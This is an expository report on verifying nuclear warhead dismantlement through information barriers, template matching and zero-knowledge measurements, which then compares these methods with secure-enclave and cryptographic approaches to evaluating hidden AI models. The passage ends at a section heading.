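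In this research, dismantling a warhead meant separating its fissile material from its explosives. One container went in and two came out. A detector can readily confirm that the expected container holds some fissile material. Showing that the other holds none is harder, because shielding can hide the material, and showing that all of it went where it should is hardest. One approach to that last problem is to search everywhere else the material could be. At Burghfield, the teams kept this search manageable by enclosing the disassembly work in a "room-within-a-room", a boundary of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors.

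The National Nuclear Security Administration's account of the exercise does not specify which attributes or thresholds the radiation equipment tested, so it offers little evidence about how accurate any particular barrier was. The exercise provides more evidence about how the two teams dealt with each other.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2016) quotes Hauck and Russell on what went wrong. The inspectors had not expected to explain why they wanted a particular authentication test, or why they would accept or reject a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled test could lead to a wrongful finding against them. The inspectors found the hosts' requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them, and the hosts became less confident that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

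Both sides had a reasonable case. An incompetent test could do an honest host serious harm, but inspectors who explain exactly what they are looking for help a dishonest host hide it. The friction arose between close allies who were legally free to share the secrets, so it would probably be worse between rivals. The two governments acknowledged the conflict between certification and authentication. They later held another authentication workshop in 2014 and began jointly developing a radiation detector for arms control.

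### Picking the machine at random

The year after the exercise, Hauck and two Los Alamos colleagues, MacArthur and Thron, proposed a procedure for giving both sides confidence in the same equipment. The parties would design it together and make several identical copies, and the host would certify them all. The inspector would then choose one at random to measure the warhead, so the host could not know in advance which copy would be used. The inspector would also take at least one other copy home to dismantle. The parties would test the chosen copy together before using it, and the inspector would never be alone with it.

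Suppose there are ten copies, the host has rigged some of them, and dismantling always exposes a rigged one. The host succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home only clean ones. If the inspector takes home one copy, the host does best by rigging five, which gives a 5/10 × 5/9 chance of success, or about 28 per cent. If the inspector takes home four, the host does best by rigging two, but the chance of success falls to about 11 per cent, and the inspector finds a rigged copy two times in three.

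These figures hold only if nobody swaps a machine after the inspector has chosen it. The inspector must track the chosen machines inside the host's building, and the teams in the UK–Norway exercise of 2010 lost sight of even a set of seals. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are not well understood.

An international inspector would also be in a weaker position than a rival state. MacArthur and colleagues note that the host demands total confidence that no secrets will leak, while the inspector gets only "appropriate" confidence in the result. They expect two things to offset this: either party can veto the design, and most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector. The IAEA has no warheads, so it would never be the host and would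 have only the veto. An AI review panel would be in the same position, because it would have no secret model for the developer to examine in return. Its main protection would be the right to reject the equipment and withhold a finding, which it would need to secure before the review began.

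## Template comparison: matching a warhead to a reference item

The UK–Norway instrument and the AVNG both tested a container against agreed numbers, which were hard to negotiate. Template comparison avoids that negotiation by checking an item against the stored signature of a reference item.

Kane, Lemley and colleagues explain in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* why agreed numbers make a weak test. Warhead designs vary so much that a range wide enough to include them all might also include objects that aren't weapons, and the host can't offer a narrower range without revealing secrets. A template keeps the exact values behind the information barrier, so the machine can check for a close match. Each type of weapon has its own template, so no single range has to fit every type. For example, a host could not publish useful limits on the dimensions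 of a weapon's components, but a machine could compare those dimensions precisely with a stored measurement. The parties have to agree only on how the machine compares signatures.

### From identifying pits to TRIS

The best-documented template system, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), grew out of a domestic tool. Since 1994, staff at the Pantex warhead plant have used a portable detector from Sandia National Laboratories to confirm which pit is in a closed container by comparing the container's gamma rays with a stored template. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how Sandia adapted the detector for arms control. A first version, demonstrated in 1997, displayed only an unclassified result. But it ran on a laptop, which an inspector can't easily examine, and it had no features to reveal tampering. Sandia finished its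 successor, TRIS, in 2001.

TRIS uses a sodium iodide crystal two inches across. The crystal measures gamma-ray energies much less precisely than the germanium detectors in the attribute systems, so neighbouring peaks blur together. This precision is enough for TRIS because it only checks whether two spectra are alike. A blurred spectrum also reveals less if it leaks.

The machine reduces each spectrum to a short list of counts, one for each of several broad energy bands. The 2001 design had 17 bands. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) lists 16, one of which combines two separate stretches of the spectrum. TRIS leaves two of the 16 out of the comparison because one is too sensitive to small calibration errors and the other contains a peak that varies between plutonium items.

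### The red and black processors

The electronics sit in a welded steel canister, which contains two physically identical computers with a steel plate between them. The "red" processor collects and analyses the secret gamma-ray data. The "black" processor runs the keypad and display and never receives the spectrum. The two communicate by light through pinholes in the plate, which prevents stray electrical signals from crossing.

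When the operator presses a key, the black processor sends the red one a number that stands for a function, such as starting a measurement. The red processor replies with another number, and the black processor displays the matching fixed message. A single fault therefore cannot put the spectrum on the display. Seager and colleagues allow three exceptions, for cryptographic keys and software fingerprints, all before the red processor measures an item or reads classified data.

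The host supplies the machine because Seager and colleagues rank protecting secrets above convincing the inspector. Under earlier treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. To check the host's machine, the inspector can compare a keyed fingerprint of each processor's software with one from a trusted copy. The inspector can also scan the canister with electric currents, which takes about ten minutes. The random crystal pattern in the welds identifies the canister. In Sandia's tests, the scans also revealed holes that staff had drilled and then plugged or welded shut.

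Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe two gaps in the first TRIS: the component that sorts gamma rays by energy sat outside the canister, and the software fingerprint did not cover one programmable chip. Their redesign corrected both. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, put the red and black processors in separate enclosures and turned the circuit boards so that inspectors could X-ray them more easily.

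### Keeping the template

A host will not let an inspector take a classified template home, and an inspector will worry that the host might replace the template if left alone with it. Kouzes and Geelhood (2002), in *Composite Signatures of Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Technologies*, report that the difficulty of storing classified data had held back work on templates. According to Yan and Glaser, this difficulty was one reason most research shifted to attributes in the 1990s.

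TRIS protects the template with a digital signature that neither side can produce alone. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the red processor combines the two to create a private key and a matching public key. The processor signs the template with the private key, which is lost when the power goes off. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to sign a different template. The host can then store the signed template, since any change to it would invalidate the signature.

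This works only if the machine deletes the private key. A rigged machine could save a copy, and the host could use it to sign a false template, so the signature is only as reliable as the inspector's authentication of the hardware. Physical custody adds some protection. Kane and colleagues suggest "dual key" storage, and *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) describes a procedure in which the parties put the template device under custody as soon as TRIS has recorded the reference item.

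### How close a match has to be

TRIS compares two signatures with a statistic called chi-square, which adds up the differences between them:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Nᵢ is the new item's count in band i, Tᵢ is the template's count, and σᵢ is the scatter to expect in the difference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the template has 10,000 counts in each of 16 bands, and that the host measured the reference item for so long that the template's own scatter is negligible. A new count then scatters by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If the new item gives 10,150 in the first band, the difference is 1.5 times the expected scatter and adds its square, 2.25, to the total. A count of 9,950 in the second band adds 0.25. An item identical to the reference adds 1 per band on average, so its total averages 16, but chance alone will push the total above 26.3 in 5 per cent of measurements.

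A cut-off of 26.3 would therefore reject one genuine warhead in 20. An honest host could expect five false rejections in a batch of 100, with less than a 1 per cent chance of having none. With a cut-off of 39.3, the rate falls to one in 1,000, and the whole batch passes about 90 per cent of the time. But the higher cut-off also accepts more substitutes, as the table shows for items whose true counts are 1 or 2 per cent above the template in every band.

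| Cut-off | Genuine items rejected | Items 1% off rejected | Items 2% off rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3 | 5% | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 32.0 | 1% | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 39.3 | 0.1% | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 64 | About 1 in 9 million | Less than 1% | 83% |

The last row is close to the rule in TRIS, which accepts an item if chi-square divided by the number of independent bands is below 4. With 16 bands, chi-square must be below 64. This limit is much looser than random scatter alone would require, and TRIS loosens the test further by adding a tolerance to each band.

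TRIS has these tolerances because real warheads of one type differ slightly. Americium-241, for instance, builds up as plutonium ages. Seager's list sets a tolerance of 20 per cent for the americium band and 1 per cent for the main plutonium-239 bands. In the example, 10 per cent too many counts in the americium band would add only about 0.25 to the total, while the same excess in a plutonium-239 band would add 50. A cheating host would try to confine any differences to the lenient bands. AI reviewers who repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results would also have to decide how much difference to accept.

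### What the Pantex tests established

Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, summarises a demonstration at Pantex of three template systems: Sandia's 1997 machine, one with a germanium detector, and one that measured neutrons and gamma rays together. The signatures of different types of weapon and component were "clearly distinguishable", but two items of the same type were very difficult to tell apart. A template therefore can't stop a host from presenting the same warhead twice, so inspectors would also need seals or tags.

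Yan and Glaser report that TRIS also reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex. In a separate blind experiment, a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types, though it had no information barrier.

These results support the claim that templates can sort real weapons by type. They are weaker evidence that templates can detect cheating, because an object built to imitate a particular warhead should be harder to reject than a warhead of another type. Neither Tewell nor Yan and Glaser give rates of false matches or false rejections. Tewell adds that only tests on a large population of similar and different items would show how tight the tolerance could be.

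Governments have not used template comparison in a treaty. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) name only one radiation detector that had been used in a nuclear weapons limitation treaty. It was a simple neutron counter, used under New START to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon.

### Finding a genuine first warhead

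One answer to the initialization problem is to take the reference item from a deployed missile. Another, from Kane and colleagues, is to derive the template statistically from many stored items that the host has declared to be of one type. That would guard against a single odd item, but not against a host that filled the store with copies of the same fake.

Choosing several deployed warheads at random is safer than choosing one. Suppose a host has 100 warheads of one type on its missiles and ten are identical dummies. An inspector who picks one has a 10 per cent chance of taking the template from a dummy. If the inspector picks three and requires them to match one another, the chance that all three are dummies is 10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98, or about 0.07 per cent. There is also a 27 per cent chance that the three will include both kinds and expose the cheating. But the inspector would have to track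 each warhead from the missile to the detector, and the host would have to let more weapons be measured.

Tewell suggests attribute measurements as another way to establish a template. He also asks whether the host should have to show that the machine rejects a wrong item (a true negative). This would help expose a machine rigged to accept everything, which would pass any test that used only genuine warheads.

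Tewell also does not say how the parties should settle a false mismatch. They could measure the item again. If false mismatches occurred only by chance, a genuine warhead would fail the 26.3 cut-off twice in a row only once in 400 cases. But a genuine warhead with slightly unusual material might fail every time, and the host might be unable to explain why without revealing how it was made. Kane and colleagues leave the follow-up procedures for the parties to negotiate or work out from experience.

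### A template on a punched card

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different way to keep the template. The host measures a warhead in private, reduces the spectrum to 12 numbers and punches them into a card. When both sides meet, the inspection machine reads the card and displays a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, which the inspector writes down. The machine then compares the card with a trusted reference item. If the item passes, both sides accept the card, and the host can keep it.

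At each later inspection, the machine reads the card again, and the inspector checks that the fingerprint has not changed. The host cannot feasibly make a different card with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because publishing a file's fingerprint prevents the owner from swapping the file later. An inspector might try to recover the secret template by fingerprinting many possible templates until one matched. To prevent this, the host also punches 208 arbitrary bits into the card, which creates far too many combinations to try.

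The template is public in the sense that anyone may know its fingerprint, and the host can also reveal parts of the card itself by covering it with a mask whose holes expose only some of the binary digits. For example, the host can show the inspector that the count in one band is below 8,192 by exposing only the digits worth 8,192 or more, which are all zero. Another mask could reveal the whole count in the band containing the calibration source's peak, so that the inspector could judge whether the calibration was plausible. TRIS does not allow this because it signs the electronic template as a whole.

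In a trial with a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, Glaser and colleagues set a cut-off that they expected to reject about one genuine item in 1,000. All 100 repeated measurements passed. The trial compared the ball with its own template, so it did not test how much warheads of one type differ or how well the system would catch a substitute.

The proposal largely removes the problem of who keeps the template, because the inspector doesn't have to trust the host's storage or believe that a machine has erased a private key. But a card made from a dummy warhead would still have a valid fingerprint, so the parties still need a genuine reference item. A rigged machine could also display the expected fingerprint while using a different template. Glaser and colleagues try to make rigging easier to detect by building their machine around a 1970s processor, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet authenticated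 an information barrier. Their machine still measures the warhead's secret spectrum, which physical zero-knowledge methods try to avoid recording.

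## Warhead measurements that never record the secret

Attribute and template machines both record a warhead's secret measurements, so the host must certify their electronics and the inspector must authenticate them. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a measurement that would ease both tasks. A genuine warhead leaves a result both sides could have predicted, and the inspection equipment never records the warhead's own signal.

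### Two cups of marbles

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) say they began work on applying them to warheads in 2012. The 2014 proposal explains the idea with marbles, in a passage quoted in Portside's *A New Way to Verify Nuclear Weapons, With Math*.

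Alice has two cups that hold the same number of marbles, somewhere between 1 and 100. She wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, she privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles and finds 100 in both. He would also have found 100 if the cups had held 45 and the buckets 55, so he learns only that the cups match.

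Now suppose Alice is cheating and the cups hold 30 and 40. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 60, which work if Bob pairs them as she hopes. If he pairs them the other way, he finds 90 and 110. No two buckets work for both pairings, so Bob catches her at least half the time. If they play five rounds, with fresh buckets and a new choice each time, her chance of passing all five is at most 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32, so Bob's chance of catching her is about 97 per cent or more.

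The analogy with cryptography is not exact. In the usual cryptographic setting, Bob can't pass his certainty on, because a third person would suspect him of inventing the record of the game. Marleau and colleagues point out that arms control needs evidence that does convince third parties, since the host and inspector both want to show that they did not collude. An AI review panel would also want to show outsiders that it had not colluded.

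### Neutrons and bubbles

The Princeton method uses neutrons as the marbles. A source fires high-energy neutrons through an item towards a row of detectors. Some materials stop more neutrons than others, so the pattern of counts forms a radiograph, a picture of the item's inside much like an X-ray. Each detector is a glass tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets, with no electronics. A neutron that interacts with a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so someone can expose the same tube twice and count the total.

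Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would work:

1. The two sides agree on a total, N_max, which is the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the source. They also agree on a statistical test.
2. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to check their calibration.
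3. The host privately preloads a set of detectors for each item with the complement of the expected radiograph. If N_max is 1,200 and a genuine warhead would add 400 bubbles to a particular detector, the host preloads it with 800.
4. The inspector names an angle and a neutron energy, and the host brings out the sets prepared for them. The inspector then decides at random which set to use with the reference item and which with each item under inspection.
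5. Both sides monitor the neutron source with their own counters during the exposure, then count the bubbles. A matching item gives about 1,200 in every detector, as if the beam had met nothing on the way.
6. The inspector picks some of the detectors for a second test. Pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and a fresh exposure shows whether the detectors work properly.

The total is never perfectly flat, because bubbles form at random. Like the gamma-ray counts in TRIS, the bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, so a total of 1,200 has a standard deviation equal to its square root, about 35, or 3 per cent.

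This scatter could reveal the secret. Suppose the host preloaded one detector with exactly 800 bubbles and another, behind thicker material, with exactly 1,100. Both totals would average 1,200, but only the bubbles from the warhead exposure would vary, by about 20 (the square root of 400) in the first detector and 10 (the square root of 100) in the second. After enough repetitions, an inspector could work out which detector was behind the thicker material. The host avoids this by preloading with neutrons too, so that the preload also varies at random. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so every total varies by about 35, regardless of how much of it came from the preload.

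With one reference item and one fake, a cheating host is in Alice's position and has an even chance of exposure each round, provided the test reliably detects a mismatch. Philippe and colleagues also calculate the odds for larger groups. With ten items, including the reference, the host's best strategy is to submit nine identical fakes with nine matching preloads. This succeeds if the inspector gives the one honest preload to the reference item, a 1 in 10 chance. If the statistical test also misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's overall chance of success is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second round with fresh detectors would reduce that chance to under 4 per cent.

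### The 2016 test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed seven detectors behind it. Bubbles in a crowded tube block one another in photographs, so the team kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles, corrected for the overlap, and summed ten exposures to reach an N_max of 1,191.

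They used a chi-square statistic, as TRIS does with its energy bands, to compare the totals with a flat result. With seven detectors, a genuine item should score about 7 on average.

| Item under the hood | Chi-square | Chance that a genuine item would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Almost zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Almost zero |
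| One steel cube removed | 88 | Almost zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The test clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The aluminium substitution was borderline and would have passed under a rule that rejected only one genuine item in 100. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated testing for differences this small.

The experiment used one angle and one neutron energy, and no uranium or plutonium. The detector preloads were always the true complement of the reference pattern, so the team tested the physics but not whether the method would catch a host who prepared false preloads.

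The method removes the need to authenticate a computer that holds a secret spectrum. An inspector can examine the detectors after a successful match because, in theory, they contain nothing secret. But until the exposure ends, the preload is a negative image of the warhead. Marleau and colleagues note that if the neutron source failed to fire, the inspector would see the whole preload. A slight misalignment would leave visible edges in the result.

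Small errors in the neutron dose could also add up. If the source were always 1 per cent too strong, a detector meant to gain 400 bubbles would gain 404, and one meant to gain 100 would gain 101. The normal scatter of 35 bubbles would hide this in one measurement. Over 300 measurements, however, the average excess of 4 would be about twice its expected scatter, and an inspector who had kept all the counts might begin to see the pattern. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of leaks deters hosts from cheating, but an honest host with badly aligned equipment would lose secrets too.

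Repeating the test, the standard way to gain certainty in cryptography, is also slow when each measurement takes tens of minutes to hours. Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. They were more positive about letting the inspector choose detectors and items at the last minute, which does not depend on neutrons or bubbles. They thought this could give inspectors much more confidence while the host kept control of the measurement.

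### MIT's secret foil

The high-energy neutrons in the Princeton test do not distinguish well between isotopes. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) warn that a host might fool the original version of the test with well-chosen substitute materials (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). The Princeton researchers have proposed adding measurements at other neutron energies. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by R. Scott Kemp, published a different solution in 2016. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, Kemp called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system".

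The MIT method sends a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead. Nuclei of each isotope absorb photons at a few precise energies, so the beam comes out weaker at those energies. The beam then strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of the remaining photons and re-emit them towards germanium detectors. Lead shields stop radiation from the warhead from reaching the detectors directly.

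The height of each peak in the detectors depends on both the warhead and the foil. In a simplified example, a warhead that lets through half the photons at one energy, followed by a foil that would produce 100 counts on its own, gives 50 counts. A warhead that lets through a quarter, followed by a foil twice as strong, also gives 50. An inspector who doesn't know which foil was used can't tell the two warheads apart by looking at that peak. But if the parties use the same foil for a reference item and a candidate, a difference between the peaks shows that the items differ.

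Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosives. They made fakes by replacing the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area, so a conventional radiograph would probably have missed the swap. In three tests with all the uranium replaced, the uranium signal differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. Replacing half the uranium gave a difference of 4.6, and a genuine item differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam varied from day to day. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations would have sorted every item correctly. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that parties more worried about false alarms might use 5, but the half-lead fake would then have passed.

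Each measurement took about an hour, but real warheads are thicker and their key isotopes give weaker signals. Vavrek and colleagues calculated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a much stronger beam and 30 detectors instead of three, could detect a full lead substitution in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for one uranium design. Their most difficult plutonium design would take about five hours. These times are extrapolations, and the experiment did not test fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape. The MIT plan is to catch those by measuring items from several random angles.

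The main advantage is that the inspector can see the detectors' data, because the foil has already masked it. The electronics no longer have to hide a readable warhead spectrum. Instead, both sides have to make sure nobody alters the foil between measurements, perhaps by keeping it in joint custody.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not strictly zero-knowledge. An inspector might combine the spectrum's several peaks to solve for both the foil and the warhead. The host could add plates of warhead material in unknown amounts to the beam's path, so that the inspector could infer at most an upper limit on what was in the warhead. The experiment omitted these plates because they would have weakened the beam. Vavrek and colleagues also want a fuller study of whether the background beneath the peaks reveals anything secret.

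### Five hundred parts and no computer

Later MIT work replaced the photons with slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a detector can separate the energies by timing. Earlier versions recorded the full spectrum digitally, and it is hard to prove that so much data contains nothing sensitive. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a circuit that counts neutrons only within agreed time windows and never records a spectrum.

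This is also an information barrier, but it is simple enough to check part by part. The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and no software. Raw detector pulses reach only 15 of them. Later stages count the pulses inside the window and show the total in binary on a row of lights. An inspector could X-ray or dismantle any part. Kowitt and colleagues contrast this with modern chips, whose millions of transistors are too small for current inspection methods to rule out hidden logic. Older processors are easier to examine, but they still run programs that someone has to authenticate.

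The team compared highly enriched uranium, as the genuine item, with depleted uranium, as the fake. They counted neutrons in one energy window where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and in another where neither material does, then divided the first rate by the second. Using a ratio stops a host from imitating uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons at every energy. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a gap of six standard deviations. A separate sheet of moderately enriched uranium in the beam served as the equivalent of MIT's secret foil, so that even the few counts the inspector saw would not directly reveal the warhead's composition.

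The result leaves out one of the three days of measurements. On that day, the neutron source was unstable and the ratios were closer together, at about 0.39 and 0.45. The team could correct that day's data only with a digital recorder, the kind of equipment the circuit is meant to replace. They plan to build the correction into a future analog version.

The circuit also leaves much of the authentication problem unsolved. A dishonest supplier could tamper with a component before delivery, and inspectors would still have to authenticate the detector, power supply, cables and neutron source. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply several copies of the equipment and the host dismantle all but two. With ten copies, they put the chance of undetected tampering at 1 in 45, which is the chance that two rigged copies would both escape dismantling. A single rigged copy would escape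 one time in five, and one might be enough to leak a secret. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

### Warhead passports

Cryptographic records serve a different purpose, keeping track of warheads between inspections. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever the host moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other side a commitment to a secret record of the event. It also sends a mathematical zero-knowledge proof that the hidden record follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time. Cryptographers have adapted the same kind of proof to hidden AI models.

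The other side can later challenge a commitment by asking to see chosen entries, such as the location and the type of work. The host must then reveal what it originally recorded. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so the host can't rewrite a warhead's history without detection. The system combines an American and a Russian fingerprint method, in case either country suspects a weakness in the other's. In Perry's prototype, producing a proof took about 33 minutes and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds.

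A valid proof shows that a record obeys the rules, but the record could be false. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep their own warhead databases accurate, since errors could lead to lost weapons. A host could still keep undeclared warheads out of the database. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the records as a foundation for other measures, such as sensors on the equipment that handles warheads and inspections of suspect sites.

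Passports might also help inspectors trust a reference item, because the host would have committed to the item's history before anyone selected it. However, the host could have committed to a false history.

### A real warhead to compare with

"You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Establishing that is the initialization problem, which Vavrek and colleagues leave open because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Marleau and colleagues note that the Princeton method needs the reference warhead at every inspection, so the inspector must be sure that nobody has swapped it between inspections. With the MIT method, the parties could in principle keep the masked reference spectrum instead, but they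 would have to preserve the foil that produced it.

University researchers can't test these methods on real warheads or classified designs. Vavrek and colleagues say nuclear weapons laboratories would have to judge whether a method is useful and secure, and they recommend involving American and possibly Russian laboratories in future work.

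## Testing a hidden model: secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Physical zero-knowledge methods compare two warheads without recording what is inside them. Nobody can test an AI model that way, because a computer has to read the weights to run the model. Suppose a panel has written 500 secret questions to test a developer's model, whose weights are also secret, and both sides want to reveal only the model's score. Neither side can safely give its file to the other.

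There are two main ways round this. The parties can run the test inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. Or the developer can run the model and supply a zero-knowledge proof that a particular set of weights produced the answers.

### From two secret files to one score

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, so the operating system and the company running the machine see only scrambled data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing a hidden model in an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, tried out a way for two organisations to approve such a test. Together, their procedures suggest seven steps:

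1. The two sides agree on a test program that takes in a model and a set of questions and releases one score. They can develop it with a public model and made-up questions.
2. The developer makes a commitment to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of the file.
3. The enclave starts the program and creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running and which public key belongs to it.
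4. Each side checks the attestation, encrypts its secret file and sends it in. It also sends the key to the file, locked so that only this enclave can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts both files, confirms that the weights match the published fingerprint, and puts the questions to the model.
6. The enclave releases the score, with a second attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions.
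7. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The fingerprint of the running software must match the approved one. The attestation must also include a random number that the checker has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old one. An attestation is stronger than the self-reported fingerprints that worried warhead engineers, because the processor signs it with a key that software cannot extract.

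A score out of 500 can take 501 values, which is about nine bits of information, compared with one bit for a red or green light. The parties could reduce this to one bit by releasing only whether the score was below the agreed limit.

The two designs differ on who may read the test code. Trask and colleagues had both organisations approve and sign all the code before the run. Schnabl and colleagues let the auditor hide its test code from the developer, since the code might reveal the test. The developer must then rely on the published program around the hidden code to release only a single result. Without a limit on that result's length, the hidden code could in principle leak the model's weights a few digits at a time.

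### A small model on rented hardware

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service. They tested the version of Meta's public model Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights. The enclave used an ordinary processor with limited memory, so they had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of general knowledge; a summarising task; and ToxicChat, which tests responses to abusive prompts. For comparison, they ran the same model at 16 bits per weight on a graphics processor without an enclave.

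| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much per token as running the model on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure is only 21.7 times because it compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor that had no enclave. Adding the enclave more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version using graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

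The gap in MMLU scores would matter more to a panel than the cost. An agreement might require a model to score below 55 per cent on a test of some dangerous skill. If the compressed version scored 51.4 per cent and the full version 58.9, the enclave would pass a model that should fail. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the 4-bit model's scores ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent across three set-ups. But a panel enforcing an upper limit would still want to test the model at full precision.

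The prototype is meant to withstand attackers who can intercept or alter network traffic, as well as attackers who control the machine and might copy its memory or roll it back to an earlier state. Its threat model excludes attacks that only stop the test from running. Everyone must trust the maker of the enclave technology, in this case Amazon, which also ran the machines.

### From GPT-2 to a Gemini model

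Trask and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The pilot's secure enclave combined an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. The pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019 whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset for the institute's questions.

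Five rows are far too few to measure a model's ability, but the pilot was mainly a test of the approval process. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the remaining time, almost 27 minutes, writing and approving a very simple test, and a realistic one would presumably take much longer. The researcher who proposed the test could also see the model's full architecture (how its layers fit together), which the developer of a private model might want to hide.

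In a pilot announced in August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its proprietary models on confidential prompts, so both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The tests ran in graphics-processor enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

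This is much stronger evidence than the Cambridge prototype or the GPT-2 pilot that a company and an outside evaluator can carry out such a test. But Flash-Lite was the lightest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it was already old, as Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview from more than a year before the announcement. Neither Isaac and colleagues nor OpenMined gives the model's size, and both accounts come from participants in the test.

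### The chip, the firmware and the building

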